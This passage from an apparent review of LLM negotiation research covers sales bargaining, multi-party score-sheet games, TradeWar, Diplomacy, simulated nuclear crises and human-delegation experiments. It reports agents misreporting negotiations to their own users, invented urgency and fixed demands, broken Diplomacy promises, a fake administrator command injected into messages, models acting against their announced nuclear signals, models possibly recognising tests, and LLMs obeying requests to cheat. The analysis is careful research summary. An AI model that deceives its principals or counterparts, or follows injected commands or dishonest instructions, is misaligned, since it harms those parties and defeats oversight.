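Selection can also reward an outcome without changing the model. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, evolved emotional scripts for buyers in 20 sales of new and used items priced between $50 and $5,000. Each script set the probabilities of moving between seven emotional states, including anger, sadness and happiness, from one message to the next. Before each message, the buyer's model received a line such as "You feel angry". A program then favoured the scripts that had saved the most money in the fewest rounds, combined and altered them, and ran the sales again.

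In one test, average savings rose from 11.4 per cent of the asking price after one generation to 41.7 per cent after five. As sellers, GPT-5-mini tended to concede to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek-V3.1 to sadness and fear. Buyers that stayed in one negative mood often got better prices, but more of their negotiations broke down, while buyers that stayed positive reached more deals. The competition between warm and dominant agents showed much the same trade-off.

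A buyer with an evolved script expressed anger regardless of what the seller had done, because anger had lowered prices before. Using anger this way on Eastbrook's clerk would be manipulation.

Long and colleagues also report that the sellers learned manipulative tactics, including invented deadlines and false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. But only the buyers' scripts evolved, and the sellers received no training or emotional instructions. Examples of sellers using these tactics cannot show that the tactics became more common as the buyers evolved. The sellers' models may have behaved this way from the start, as the untrained models in *Used Car Salesbots?* did. The evolved displays of emotion are better evidence of the effects of selecting for price.

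### When the user is in the conversation

In these experiments, the principal exists only as a few lines in the agent's instructions. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what changes when an agent can talk to its user while it negotiates. They ran eight recent models through seven games, for a total of 11,200 runs. Both sides used the same model, but in half of the runs one side also had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. That side's agent could consult the user in private and needed the user's consent to close a deal.

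Having a user to consult raised a side's payout by 13.7 per cent on average. The gain was about 36 per cent in a simple sale and 26 per cent when the two sides divided $100, but it was not clear in two games where the parties had to find good trades among several items. In a simple sale, whatever one side gains the other loses, and in these experiments the other side had no user to consult. If both councils supervised their software, much of the advantage might disappear.

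Agents with users bargained harder than agents without them. They made 5.0 offers on average rather than 2.9, and conceded less each time. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.4 per cent of runs, compared with 2.9 per cent without a user. One user told the agent that a figure was a goal, that it could settle for less and that it should not make up a tougher limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

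An LLM judge also looked for other misconduct. Towards users, this meant misreporting the negotiation, claiming offers the agent had not made, or inventing urgency. Towards the other side, it meant inaccurate statements about the state of the talks, invented urgency, or terms outside the scope of the deal. To separate the effect of a user's presence from the effect of their help, Pan and colleagues added a silent user, who gave only answers such as "I'll leave it to you", and another who gave real answers only at the start.

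| | No user | Silent user | User who helps only at the start | User who helps throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in payout | – | −0.3% | +7.0% | +13.7% |
| Misconduct towards the other side | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Misconduct towards the user | Impossible | 8.6% | 8.8% | 14.3% |

The payout depended on what the user said, but much of the misconduct appeared even when the user said nothing useful. In one run, an agent told a silent user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in 50 per cent of runs, compared with 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

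The 14.3 per cent rate of misreporting to users has no baseline, because an agent without a user has nobody to misreport to. Most of the misconduct towards the other side consisted of inaccurate statements about the talks, which could be honest errors. Longer negotiations explain about a third of the increase in this misconduct. Agents with a user also start with less information, because they have to ask for the user's preferences instead of finding them in their instructions.

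The low rates don't contradict the scores in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where misleading claims were normal, because the two studies count different things. A seller that calls $1.95 fair when it would accept $1.29 gets a low honesty score in *Used Car Salesbots?*, but the other study would probably not count the claim as misconduct.

Misconduct had almost no correlation with payout, so a reward for price can't fully explain it, and training on price alone would give a model little reason to stop. A council that judged its AI negotiator only by the terms it obtained would also miss the misconduct. The council would have to compare what the system reported with what the other side had written.

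### Agents with nobody behind them

Some of these failures do not depend on having a real principal. For example, an agent that pays more than its written limit has failed, whoever wrote the limit. Other questions require experiments with people whose interests are at stake.

The researchers give each agent its preferences as numbers, so the principal can't be wrong about what it wants or change its mind after hearing the other side. Even the users in Pan and colleagues' experiment had fixed preferences, and no user lost money or trust when an agent misled it.

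These negotiations also end when the agents agree. No one delivers the rice or moves into the flat, so researchers can detect false statements but not broken promises, which they can detect in the records of Diplomacy games. The agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* also had no memory of earlier negotiations, so an agent that misled its counterpart faced no suspicion the next time. Millford, by contrast, would have to negotiate with Eastbrook's clerk again the following summer.

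The experiments may also make AI negotiators look more dangerous than they would be in use. Liang and Xu left out the cost checks, approval rules and human sign-off that companies put around such systems, to see how the models themselves behaved. A few lines of ordinary code could block any deal above the council's limit.

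## Simulated diplomacy, trade talks and crises

Governments seldom negotiate under a limit as simple as Millford's $500,000. They may need several other governments to accept the same package, and they may not learn for years whether a deal was worth signing. In a crisis, they also bargain through threats. Researchers have tested LLMs on each of these problems, but they had to invent the parties and their goals.

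### Score sheets for several parties

Many tests of bargaining among several parties use scoreable games, which Lawrence Susskind described in 1985 as a way to teach negotiation. Each party receives a private sheet that assigns points to every option on every issue. A party's score for a package is the sum of the points for the options in it. Its threshold, or reservation value, is the score it would get without a deal.

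Suppose that Millford, Eastbrook and the irrigation district are negotiating a joint agreement on the reservoir, and that each has a threshold of 65.

| Issue | Option | Millford | Eastbrook | Irrigation district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August releases | High | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| | Low | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Repair costs | Split by water used | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| | Split equally | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Length of agreement | Two years | 15 | 20 | 30 |
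| | Ten years | 30 | 10 | 10 |

A package of high releases, costs split by use and a two-year term gives Millford 50 + 10 + 15 = 75 points, Eastbrook 80 and the district 70. It is the only one of the eight possible packages that meets all three thresholds. A ten-year term would raise Millford's score to 90, but the district would get only 50 and refuse.

### Spotting a saboteur and still failing to agree

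*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can protect themselves from a party that negotiates in bad faith, using a larger game of this kind. The five parties were organisations, not states, and included a company, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety body. They negotiated over five issues with four options each, which made 1,024 possible packages, and a deal needed four of the five votes. The aviation safety body had secret instructions to prevent any agreement while appearing to bargain normally. In the main set of games, two of the other four parties had instructions to bargain hard, and eight to ten packages satisfied all four of them.

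The same parties played 20 games in a row, and the researchers repeated each series ten times. After every game, the agents rated how much they trusted each of the others and carried the ratings into the next game. By the fifth game, they gave the saboteur the lowest rating in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments.

This knowledge made no statistically significant difference to how often the agents reached a deal. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 47 per cent of games without ratings and in 47 to 53 per cent with them. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the corresponding rates were 41.5 per cent and 41 to 46.5 per cent.

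The score sheet above helps to explain why. Suppose a landowners' association joins the reservoir talks, secretly wants them to fail, and votes against everything. If a deal needs three of the four votes, the other three parties must now all accept. Millford's system, instructed to bargain hard, rejects a package worth 75 because it is holding out for 90. The talks fail because the system doesn't recognise that its own vote has become decisive, even though it has correctly identified the saboteur. Sarker and colleagues found near misses of this kind in about 90 per cent of Gemini's games that ended without a deal, and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's. The agent that held out recognised in 0.8 per cent of cases that its vote was decisive.

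The researchers then added guidance on how to use the ratings when making proposals and voting. Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 percentage points over its rate without ratings. Most of the improvement came from using the ratings better rather than from forming better ones. In a second set of games, with only one hard bargainer, Grok received the ratings it had formed before it had any guidance, and adding the guidance raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points. Random ratings with the same guidance produced no significant gain. The researchers use the term "trust–agreement gap" for the agreements that agents lose by using their ratings badly. The guidance made no clear difference to Gemini.

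Not all LLMs show this gap. The study concentrated on Gemini and Grok partly because other models already agreed too often to leave much room for improvement. Without any ratings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a deal in 94.5 per cent of games and hardly ever accepted a package below its threshold. But a high agreement rate can also be a bad sign. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4-Mini agreed in 99.5 per cent of games, but about two-thirds of the time at least one party accepted a deal that was worse for it than no deal.

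### Trade deals that take effect

The value of a trade agreement depends on what happens after the signing, so it can't be read off a score sheet fixed in advance. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries whose signed terms change who trades with whom. Each run covers five years in quarterly steps, with negotiations once a year. The agents bargain in ordinary language, but the only terms that count are changes in a tariff or in the share of a product that one country buys from another. A program checks that the terms are possible and then applies them.

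A deal between two countries therefore affects others. Suppose a country buys 20 per cent of its cobalt from one supplier, 50 from a second and 30 from a third, and agrees to raise the first supplier's share to 30 per cent. The other two suppliers' combined share then falls from 80 per cent to 70, and cutting each in proportion leaves them with 43.75 and 26.25. Countries can also receive less than they ordered. If an exporter can produce 100 units and two customers with equal priority order 60 and 90, the program allots them 40 and 60.

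At the end, each country gets a score based on growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and whether it met its supply targets. Kong and colleagues ran about 500 episodes, and all the LLM agents used GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the averages for five kinds of agent when they played against each other.

| Agent | Proposals accepted | Final economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
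| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| LLM with a prompt | 75% | 57.1 |
| LLM with memory of the current episode | 80% | 60.2 |
| Adaptive LLM (TACTIC) | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the rate of agreement is a poor guide to the value of the agreements, and their examples support this. Some agents agreed warmly on "market access" without naming any term the program could apply, and others signed valid terms that delivered little. But in the table, the five agents rank in the same order by agreement rate as by economic score. The agreement rate is mainly a poor guide to the size of the differences between agents. The adaptive agent's agreement rate was only 5 points higher than that of the agent with memory, but its economic score was 8.6 points higher.

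TACTIC records what each signed term actually delivered, reviews its failures and keeps a profile of each counterpart's reliability. If a supplier signs for 60 units and delivers 40, TACTIC rates it as less reliable next time, however friendly it was. Over 20 consecutive episodes, TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. That rise overstates how much it learned, because a version that kept no memory between episodes also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2. The 8-point difference between their final scores is a better estimate of the benefit of memory. When the researchers introduced an energy crisis, TACTIC's score fell by 25 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the LLM with only a prompt.

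The researchers designed TACTIC and the simulation together, and they acknowledge that the agent may be unusually well suited to it. The scores also cover only the countries that each agent ran, so they don't show whether TACTIC's skill helped or hurt its trading partners.

### General-purpose LLMs at the Diplomacy board

A program puts signed tariffs into effect in TradeWar, but players in Diplomacy decide whether to keep their promises. Cicero needed special training on human games to play Diplomacy with free conversation, while general-purpose LLMs can now play it without that training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and lets any LLM negotiate and give orders.

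Each model played France in 20 games of Diplomacy against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score rewarded survival, supply centres and early victory. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2 at 40.6, while the smallest models scored about 30. These scores can't be compared with Cicero's, because Cicero was scored differently and played against people, who are presumably much harder to beat than six copies of a small model.

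Duffy and colleagues measured how often four models kept their promises, using eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked them against France's next orders. The table shows the share of promises each model broke.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
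| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent. Cicero's rate of 0.8 per cent was a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise, so it can't be compared directly with these figures.

The researchers call these broken promises betrayals, and suggest that the models kept the promises that restricted them least. The table fits at least as well with the models keeping the promises that were easiest to carry out. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but has to write a correct order to support someone else's army. The same study found that the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders, and that support orders were rare and often invalid, so some of the apparent betrayals may have been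 mistakes. The difference between Gemini and Kimi-K2 on promises not to attack is better evidence of bad faith, because breaking such a promise takes a deliberate order.

Play also depended heavily on the prompt. With the original instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9 per cent of the time. The researchers then wrote three increasingly aggressive versions, the last of which described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of units holding their positions fell to 24.1 per cent. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games in ten with the original prompt and nine in ten with the most aggressive one.

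In another experiment, the researchers set up a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Mistral-Small played all the other countries. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time, but inserting a fake command from an administrator into the message did so 31 per cent of the time. A human ambassador wouldn't change sides because of such a message. A larger model might also resist it, but the experiment tested only Mistral-Small.

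Good relations may have limited o3's gains. Other countries stayed friendly towards it even as it grew, which is unusual in these games. When the researchers removed conversation, its lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suggest that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, it stayed loyal even though this hurt its results, but o3 was not among the four models whose promises they checked.

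### Signals in simulated nuclear crises

Studies of LLMs in military crises began to appear in 2024. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Rivera and colleagues found that several LLMs tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios, and Lamparth and colleagues found LLMs significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Other early work found that using AI in a wargame does not necessarily lead to escalation.

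Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne used a number for each in his analysis, up to 1,000 for all-out war.

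Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini did so 50 per cent of the time. The next table shows the share of games in which each model reached the most dangerous options.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher (450+) | Threat of strategic strikes or higher (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
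| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of games. This may overstate how often weapons were fired, because the figure counts every choice numbered 450 or above, including 850, which is a threat. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because of such a replacement. Gemini chose all-out war once.

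Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a token gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. When a model backed down, it only reduced the violence. Threats seldom worked, with opponents de-escalating after only a quarter of nuclear threats or strikes.

Payne argues that Claude deliberately built up trust and then exploited it. Claude's mild actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 60 to 70 per cent of its more aggressive actions went beyond what it had announced. Part of this pattern would appear even if announcements and actions differed at random, because an action near the bottom of the scale can hardly be more aggressive than its announcement, and an action near the top can hardly be less aggressive.

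In some cases, a model's action nonetheless clearly didn't match its signal. In one game, Claude announced nuclear posturing but threatened strategic strikes instead. Payne quotes its private reasoning as an acknowledgement of the strategy, but the passage compares Claude's move with the one it expected from its opponent and doesn't mention the false announcement. As with Cicero's promise to England, the mismatch is documented, but whether the model intended to deceive is a matter of interpretation.

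His main example of GPT-5.2's cunning is weaker. After 18 turns of restraint, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose exactly that. An accident generated by the simulation turned it into all-out war, so the game recorded a surprise all-out attack. If the match rates are also based on recorded actions, they count some accidents as broken signals.

The effect of deadlines matters more for ordinary negotiation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents learned to take advantage of it, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level every time and won six of eight. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, it would be wise to test any system for Millford on a case with a deadline, such as wells that will run dry within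 days.

### Advice that changes with the country

A crisis game takes many turns, and each result depends on the opponent. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method to compare models. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI wrote 400 short scenarios, each with two or three possible responses. In one, a state regrets a border treaty and must either accept it or send troops to occupy the disputed area. The researchers then inserted different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions.

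Of the seven 2024 models tested, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven showed some bias by country, often giving less aggressive advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

This bias would matter in a negotiation because two governments that consulted the same model about the same dispute might receive different advice based on their countries' names, and neither would see the other's advice. Jensen and colleagues don't claim that either answer would be wrong, since foreign policy questions have no established correct answers. Their test also doesn't show how a model would bargain, because the model only chooses between two or three sentences and can't propose arbitration, ask for a week's delay or offer to buy the disputed land.

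### From simulations to real diplomacy

The models' refusal to concede in Payne's games may be due as much to the victory conditions as to the models themselves. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a leader who conceded anything risked falling behind. Real crises, by contrast, can end in an arrangement that both governments describe as a success.

The prompts also encouraged dramatic behavior. Some scenarios included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and the models repeated it when they explained why they had attacked. The briefing for one of the two leaders described an unpredictable character. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it wrote about using its reputation for unpredictability, but Claude wrote much the same when it played that leader. This behavior should not cause alarm, because the models were playing the role they were given.

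The simulations largely leave out domestic politics. In the CSIS scenarios, labour unions that oppose a trade deal appear in one sentence of background, and the model can ignore them without consequence, whereas a real government might lose a vote in its legislature. The simulations could therefore be too pessimistic about crises in which public fear of war would restrain a leader. They could also be too optimistic about sensible compromises that would bring the government down.

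A model may also recognise that it is in a test. A story about "State Alpha" and "State Beta" looks like a game, and a model that treats it as one might launch missiles it would never recommend to a real minister. A model that recognises a safety test could also behave better than usual. The results can't show whether recognising the test changed a model's behaviour, or in which direction.

The best reply to these objections is that different models behaved differently under the same rules, and the rules can't explain that. GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as a strategy, while Gemini did so in 29 per cent of turns. Some tendencies also seem to carry over from one game to another. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier run tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's models exploited cooperative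 opponents, and OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when this put them at a disadvantage. Payne sees close parallels in the nuclear games. The comparison with human experts also helps, because if experts and LLMs face the same invented crisis and the LLMs are more aggressive, the fact that the crisis is invented can't be the only cause.

This reply applies only to tendencies that persist when the prompt changes, and several of the most dramatic ones did not. GPT-5.2's restraint disappeared in the scenarios with deadlines, and a more aggressive prompt tripled Devstral-Small's wins. Lamparth and colleagues also found that LLMs were highly sensitive to how a scenario was framed. The simulations are therefore better evidence that a model can bluff, escalate or miss an obvious deal than of how often it would do so for a foreign ministry. A ministry could learn more by running its own instructions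 through the same dispute many times, changing only the deadline or the countries' names, and giving the same cases to its diplomats.

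## Experiments with people who hand negotiation to an AI

A ministry that tested its negotiation software on invented disputes would know little about how its officials would behave when using it. The person who writes the software's mandate may ask for conduct they would avoid themselves, may earn more or less than they would by negotiating without it, and may not notice when it serves them badly. Researchers have studied these possibilities with volunteers, mostly recruited online and playing for small sums.

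### The tactics people authorise

In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) adapted the list of tactics that Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue had given to MBA students. People rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). The researchers combined the ratings for misrepresentation, withholding information and strategic displays of negative emotion into one deception score.

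In the first study, 741 Americans imagined negotiating over something important, such as a house. Those who imagined doing it themselves had an average deception score of 3.86, compared with 4.17 for those who imagined programming an AI agent to do it. The gap is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A second study with 173 people found a similar gap, 3.74 to 4.00, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

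Delegation seems to have affected novices most. Among people who imagined negotiating in person, those who called themselves experienced accepted more deception than novices did. Among people who imagined programming an agent, novices accepted nearly as much as experienced negotiators. A small town's council rarely negotiates, so it is closer to the novices.

The score combines acts that differ a lot morally, such as hiding one's real limit and lying about one's interests. In the first study, withholding averaged 5.09 and misrepresentation 3.69, so a higher combined score could mean that people were more willing to withhold information but no more willing to lie. Also, nobody in the first two studies actually negotiated.

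Mell and colleagues set out to challenge earlier experiments by de Melo and colleagues, which had found the opposite. In those experiments, people who programmed an agent treated others more fairly than people who dealt with them directly, perhaps because the programmers wrote their instructions in advance rather than in the heat of the moment. The findings may be compatible, because a person can want a fair division and still be willing to bluff to get it.

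In the third study, 190 people used the questionnaire to program an agent, then spent ten minutes negotiating how to divide 20 items with what they believed was another participant's agent. The researchers had built the opposing agents to be either tough or fair, and either nice or nasty. When a participant wrote "Your offer sucks!", one nasty agent replied, "Well, so does your face!" After the negotiation, participants could change their own agent's settings.

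Rudeness had no reliable effect on the settings, but toughness did. People lowered their deception score from 4.30 to 3.99 after facing a fair agent and raised it from 4.10 to 4.32 after facing a tough one. *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics* (Young, 2020) reports both changes as findings. Only the fall was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was also significant. The tough agents had demanded nearly everything at first, but none of the agents, tough or fair, had lied or hidden anything. The tough agents finished with 36.6 points on average, compared with 32.0 for the fair ones.

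According to Young, the researchers concluded that an agent should become more deceptive after meeting a tough opponent to represent its user accurately. This view of representation is questionable, because a mayor who wants to lie after a bad meeting may not want to the next morning, and her council may never have wanted to.

### Requests for dishonesty

The most detailed evidence on what people ask of machines comes from tasks that don't involve negotiation. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported 1, two for a 2 and so on. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, while someone who reported ten sixes would earn 60. The whole project consisted of 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants, according to *AI assistants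 encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025).

In the first study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine do it, and the method of instructing the machine varied:

| How the person reported | What the person had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personally | Enter each result | About 95% |
| Through rules | State what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
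| Through examples | Choose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine on | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

One set of examples was accurate, one always reported a six, and one sometimes exaggerated. A separate group of people could mostly predict how a machine trained on each set would behave, so the people who chose a dishonest set probably knew what they were choosing.

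A second study let 801 people decide whether to delegate. About half did, and they were honest at almost the same rates as people in the first study. The cheating was therefore not just a reaction to being made to use a machine.

These percentages can't be applied to bargaining. The die-roll task has no counterpart who listens, doubts and retaliates. Strudler and Carson also defend some bluffs about limits, while no one defends misreporting a die roll. The effect of a loosely worded goal is more likely to apply, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to dice. Millford's mandate was such a goal, since it didn't list what the system could or could not say.

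Giving an AI a goal may be even more dangerous in a negotiation than in a die-roll task, because the request seems more innocent. People who set the dial to profit can only be asking for false reports, since there is no honest way to earn more from a die. But a council that asks for the lowest price can sincerely expect its system to get it through good arguments. The system may still deceive the other side against the council's wishes, since the LLMs in *Used Car Salesbots?* misled their counterparts without being asked to.

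People can also delegate by choosing an agent based on its past behavior. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed people how several agents had reported past die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A council that chose its AI negotiator by the average price it had obtained for other towns could also select a dishonest one without knowing it.

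### Which agents obeyed

LLMs take instructions in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues could give the same instructions to machines and to people. They asked 390 participants to write die-roll instructions for both, and recruited 975 others to carry them out. According to the participants who wrote them, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. These participants did not clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from people.

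The human and AI agents differed much more. Three of the four LLMs tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) obeyed 98 per cent of the requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent. Many human agents reported the rolls honestly instead, even though they gave up money by disobeying. The difference persisted when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and gave machines the instructions meant for people, so it did not come from the wording.

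In a second task, closer to ordinary life, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35 per cent tax would go to the Red Cross. Here the writers did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 82.9 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85.0 per cent for human agents. The LLMs complied less often than in the die-roll task but still carried out about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating.

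The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. But GPT-4, the oldest of them, was the easiest to restrain, so there was no sign of steady improvement within this group.

The researchers tried three messages to restrain the models. The first, which ChatGPT had condensed from AI companies' ethics statements, was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The second said that inaccurate reports of die rolls are dishonest, and the third forbade misreporting them under any circumstances. They put each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The explicit ban at the end of the request worked best, though it usually did not stop all the cheating. Scientific American describes the general reminder's effect as negligible to moderate.

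This safeguard would be harder to use in a negotiation. A person who wants to cheat won't add the ban, so the software's provider would have to know beforehand which statements to forbid and add the ban automatically. "Do not misreport die rolls" covers every lie in that game, but for Millford, a ban on false claims about the council's limit would not have stopped the system from inventing an aquifer.

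### Distance, vagueness and deniability

One proposed reason why delegation might weaken people's scruples is moral distance. If software tells the lie, the harm may feel less like the person's own act. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that delegating is "like having a buffer that lowers your own moral accountability".

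Gratch and Fast (2022), in *The power to harm*, treat this as a question of power. Someone with an AI assistant can dictate both what it does and how, and so chooses the ethical values that govern how it treats other people. *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2023) adds that colleagues normally form bonds and object to each other's misconduct, and that these checks weaken when they deal with each other through virtual assistants. If Millford's mayor had to tell the clerk about the imaginary aquifer in person, the clerk might ask to see the engineers' report, and the mayor would have to keep lying to someone she knows.

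Vague instructions could also matter, because a person who sets a goal never has to put the dishonest act into words. And vagueness offers deniability, since the principal can later claim, to others or to themselves, that they never asked for a lie. (Whether a court would accept that excuse is a matter for contract law.)

The die-roll experiments partly separate these explanations. People who wrote rules had to spell out each false report, so their instructions were neither vague nor easy to deny. Their honesty was still about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reported the rolls themselves, a drop that Köbis and colleagues had not predicted. Moral distance is a plausible cause, and it could also explain the results of Mell and colleagues' questionnaire, which named every tactic explicitly.

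Replacing rules with a goal lowered honesty by about another 60 points. This was the larger effect, but a goal is vaguer than a rule and also easier to deny, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated with each method. People apparently took advantage of a vague method when they had one, but did not delegate in order to get it. Questions about the participants' moral emotions produced no clear pattern. A better test of deniability would vary whether someone later asks the principals what they meant.

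There is little sign that people give more dishonest instructions to a machine than to a person. In the die-roll task, they wrote much the same requests for human agents as for LLMs. A council might therefore give a human lawyer as irresponsible a brief as it would give an AI, but the lawyer would be more likely to refuse the worst instructions.

Requiring principals to write explicit rules looks like the most promising safeguard on their side, given the gap between 15 and 75 per cent. Writing rules for a long negotiation would be laborious, but a council could at least be required to approve each factual claim before its system made it. Köbis and colleagues also suggest that people do the task themselves by default, and 74 per cent of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves in future. The researchers did not test whether such a default would reduce cheating.

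### The role people liked and the role that earned most

Besides the risk of dishonesty, a principal such as a council should consider whether delegating would get it better terms. Zhu and colleagues tested this with the advisor, coach and delegate in a game for three players, each holding coloured chips with private values. On each of nine turns, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the others privately accept or decline. All 243 participants played one game with each kind of help, deciding at every turn whether to use it. They received $10 and a bonus that averaged $4.50.

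| Help available | Share of the attainable gain captured by the group | Participants who would choose it for another game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21.4% |
| Advisor | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15.2% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19.3% |

Groups thus gained almost nothing from the most popular kind of help and the most from the delegate, which fewer than one in five preferred. But the delegate's advantage of 8.4 percentage points was statistically significant only before correction for the three comparisons with unaided groups. The unaided groups also came from an earlier experiment, although it used the same recruitment criteria, pay and interface. People who used the delegate for about half of their offers did slightly better than the 59.5 per cent that groups captured in simulations where the AI played every seat, so their result may be partly due to luck.

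More surprisingly, the delegate also benefited players who never used it to make an offer. When it was available, these players each captured 21.8 per cent of the attainable group gain, and those who did use it to make offers each captured 20.1 per cent. Players without access to it had captured 17.9 per cent. Zhu and colleagues attribute nearly half of the delegate's total benefit to gains by players who made no offers through it.

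They attribute this to the delegate's offers. People tend to be cautious, but the delegate proposed larger and more lopsided trades that made both sides better off. Players who accepted the delegate's offers gained more than those who accepted offers people made themselves, a statistically clear difference. The proposer gained slightly less on average, because the delegate gave up part of the benefit to get the trade accepted. If Millford's system behaved this way, Eastbrook could gain at least as much from it as Millford did.

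The gain for non-users is less certain than the better offers. It was not significant after correction, and non-users had chosen to play without help, so they may have been better players to begin with. However, people who declined the advisor did no better than unaided players, which is evidence against that explanation.

When people used the advisor, their edits and refusals seem to have removed many of the large trades. Participants who liked the advisor often valued being in charge. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Their choice may have been reasonable, because the instructions deliberately did not mention that the model played better than people, and nobody had more than nine turns to find out. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting people veto a delegate's move before it takes effect. This might make delegation more acceptable, but it might also bring back the caution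 that made the advisor unprofitable.

### How people shape the agents they instruct

The delegate in the chip game was the same for everyone, but most AI negotiators follow instructions written by a particular person. Imas, Lee and Misra found in *Agentic Interactions* that these negotiators did not make negotiations more uniform, even though everybody uses much the same software.

Participants wrote a "strategic playbook" for an AI agent that would sell a 2020 Toyota Camry, and another for an agent that would buy it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000. Participants could rehearse as often as they liked before submitting their playbooks. Their agents then bargained with other participants' agents, and participants earned more when their agents secured more of the surplus.

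When people negotiated the same sale directly, an even split was the most common result. The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people negotiating directly, and probably more. Every participant had the same goal, so differing goals cannot explain the variation.

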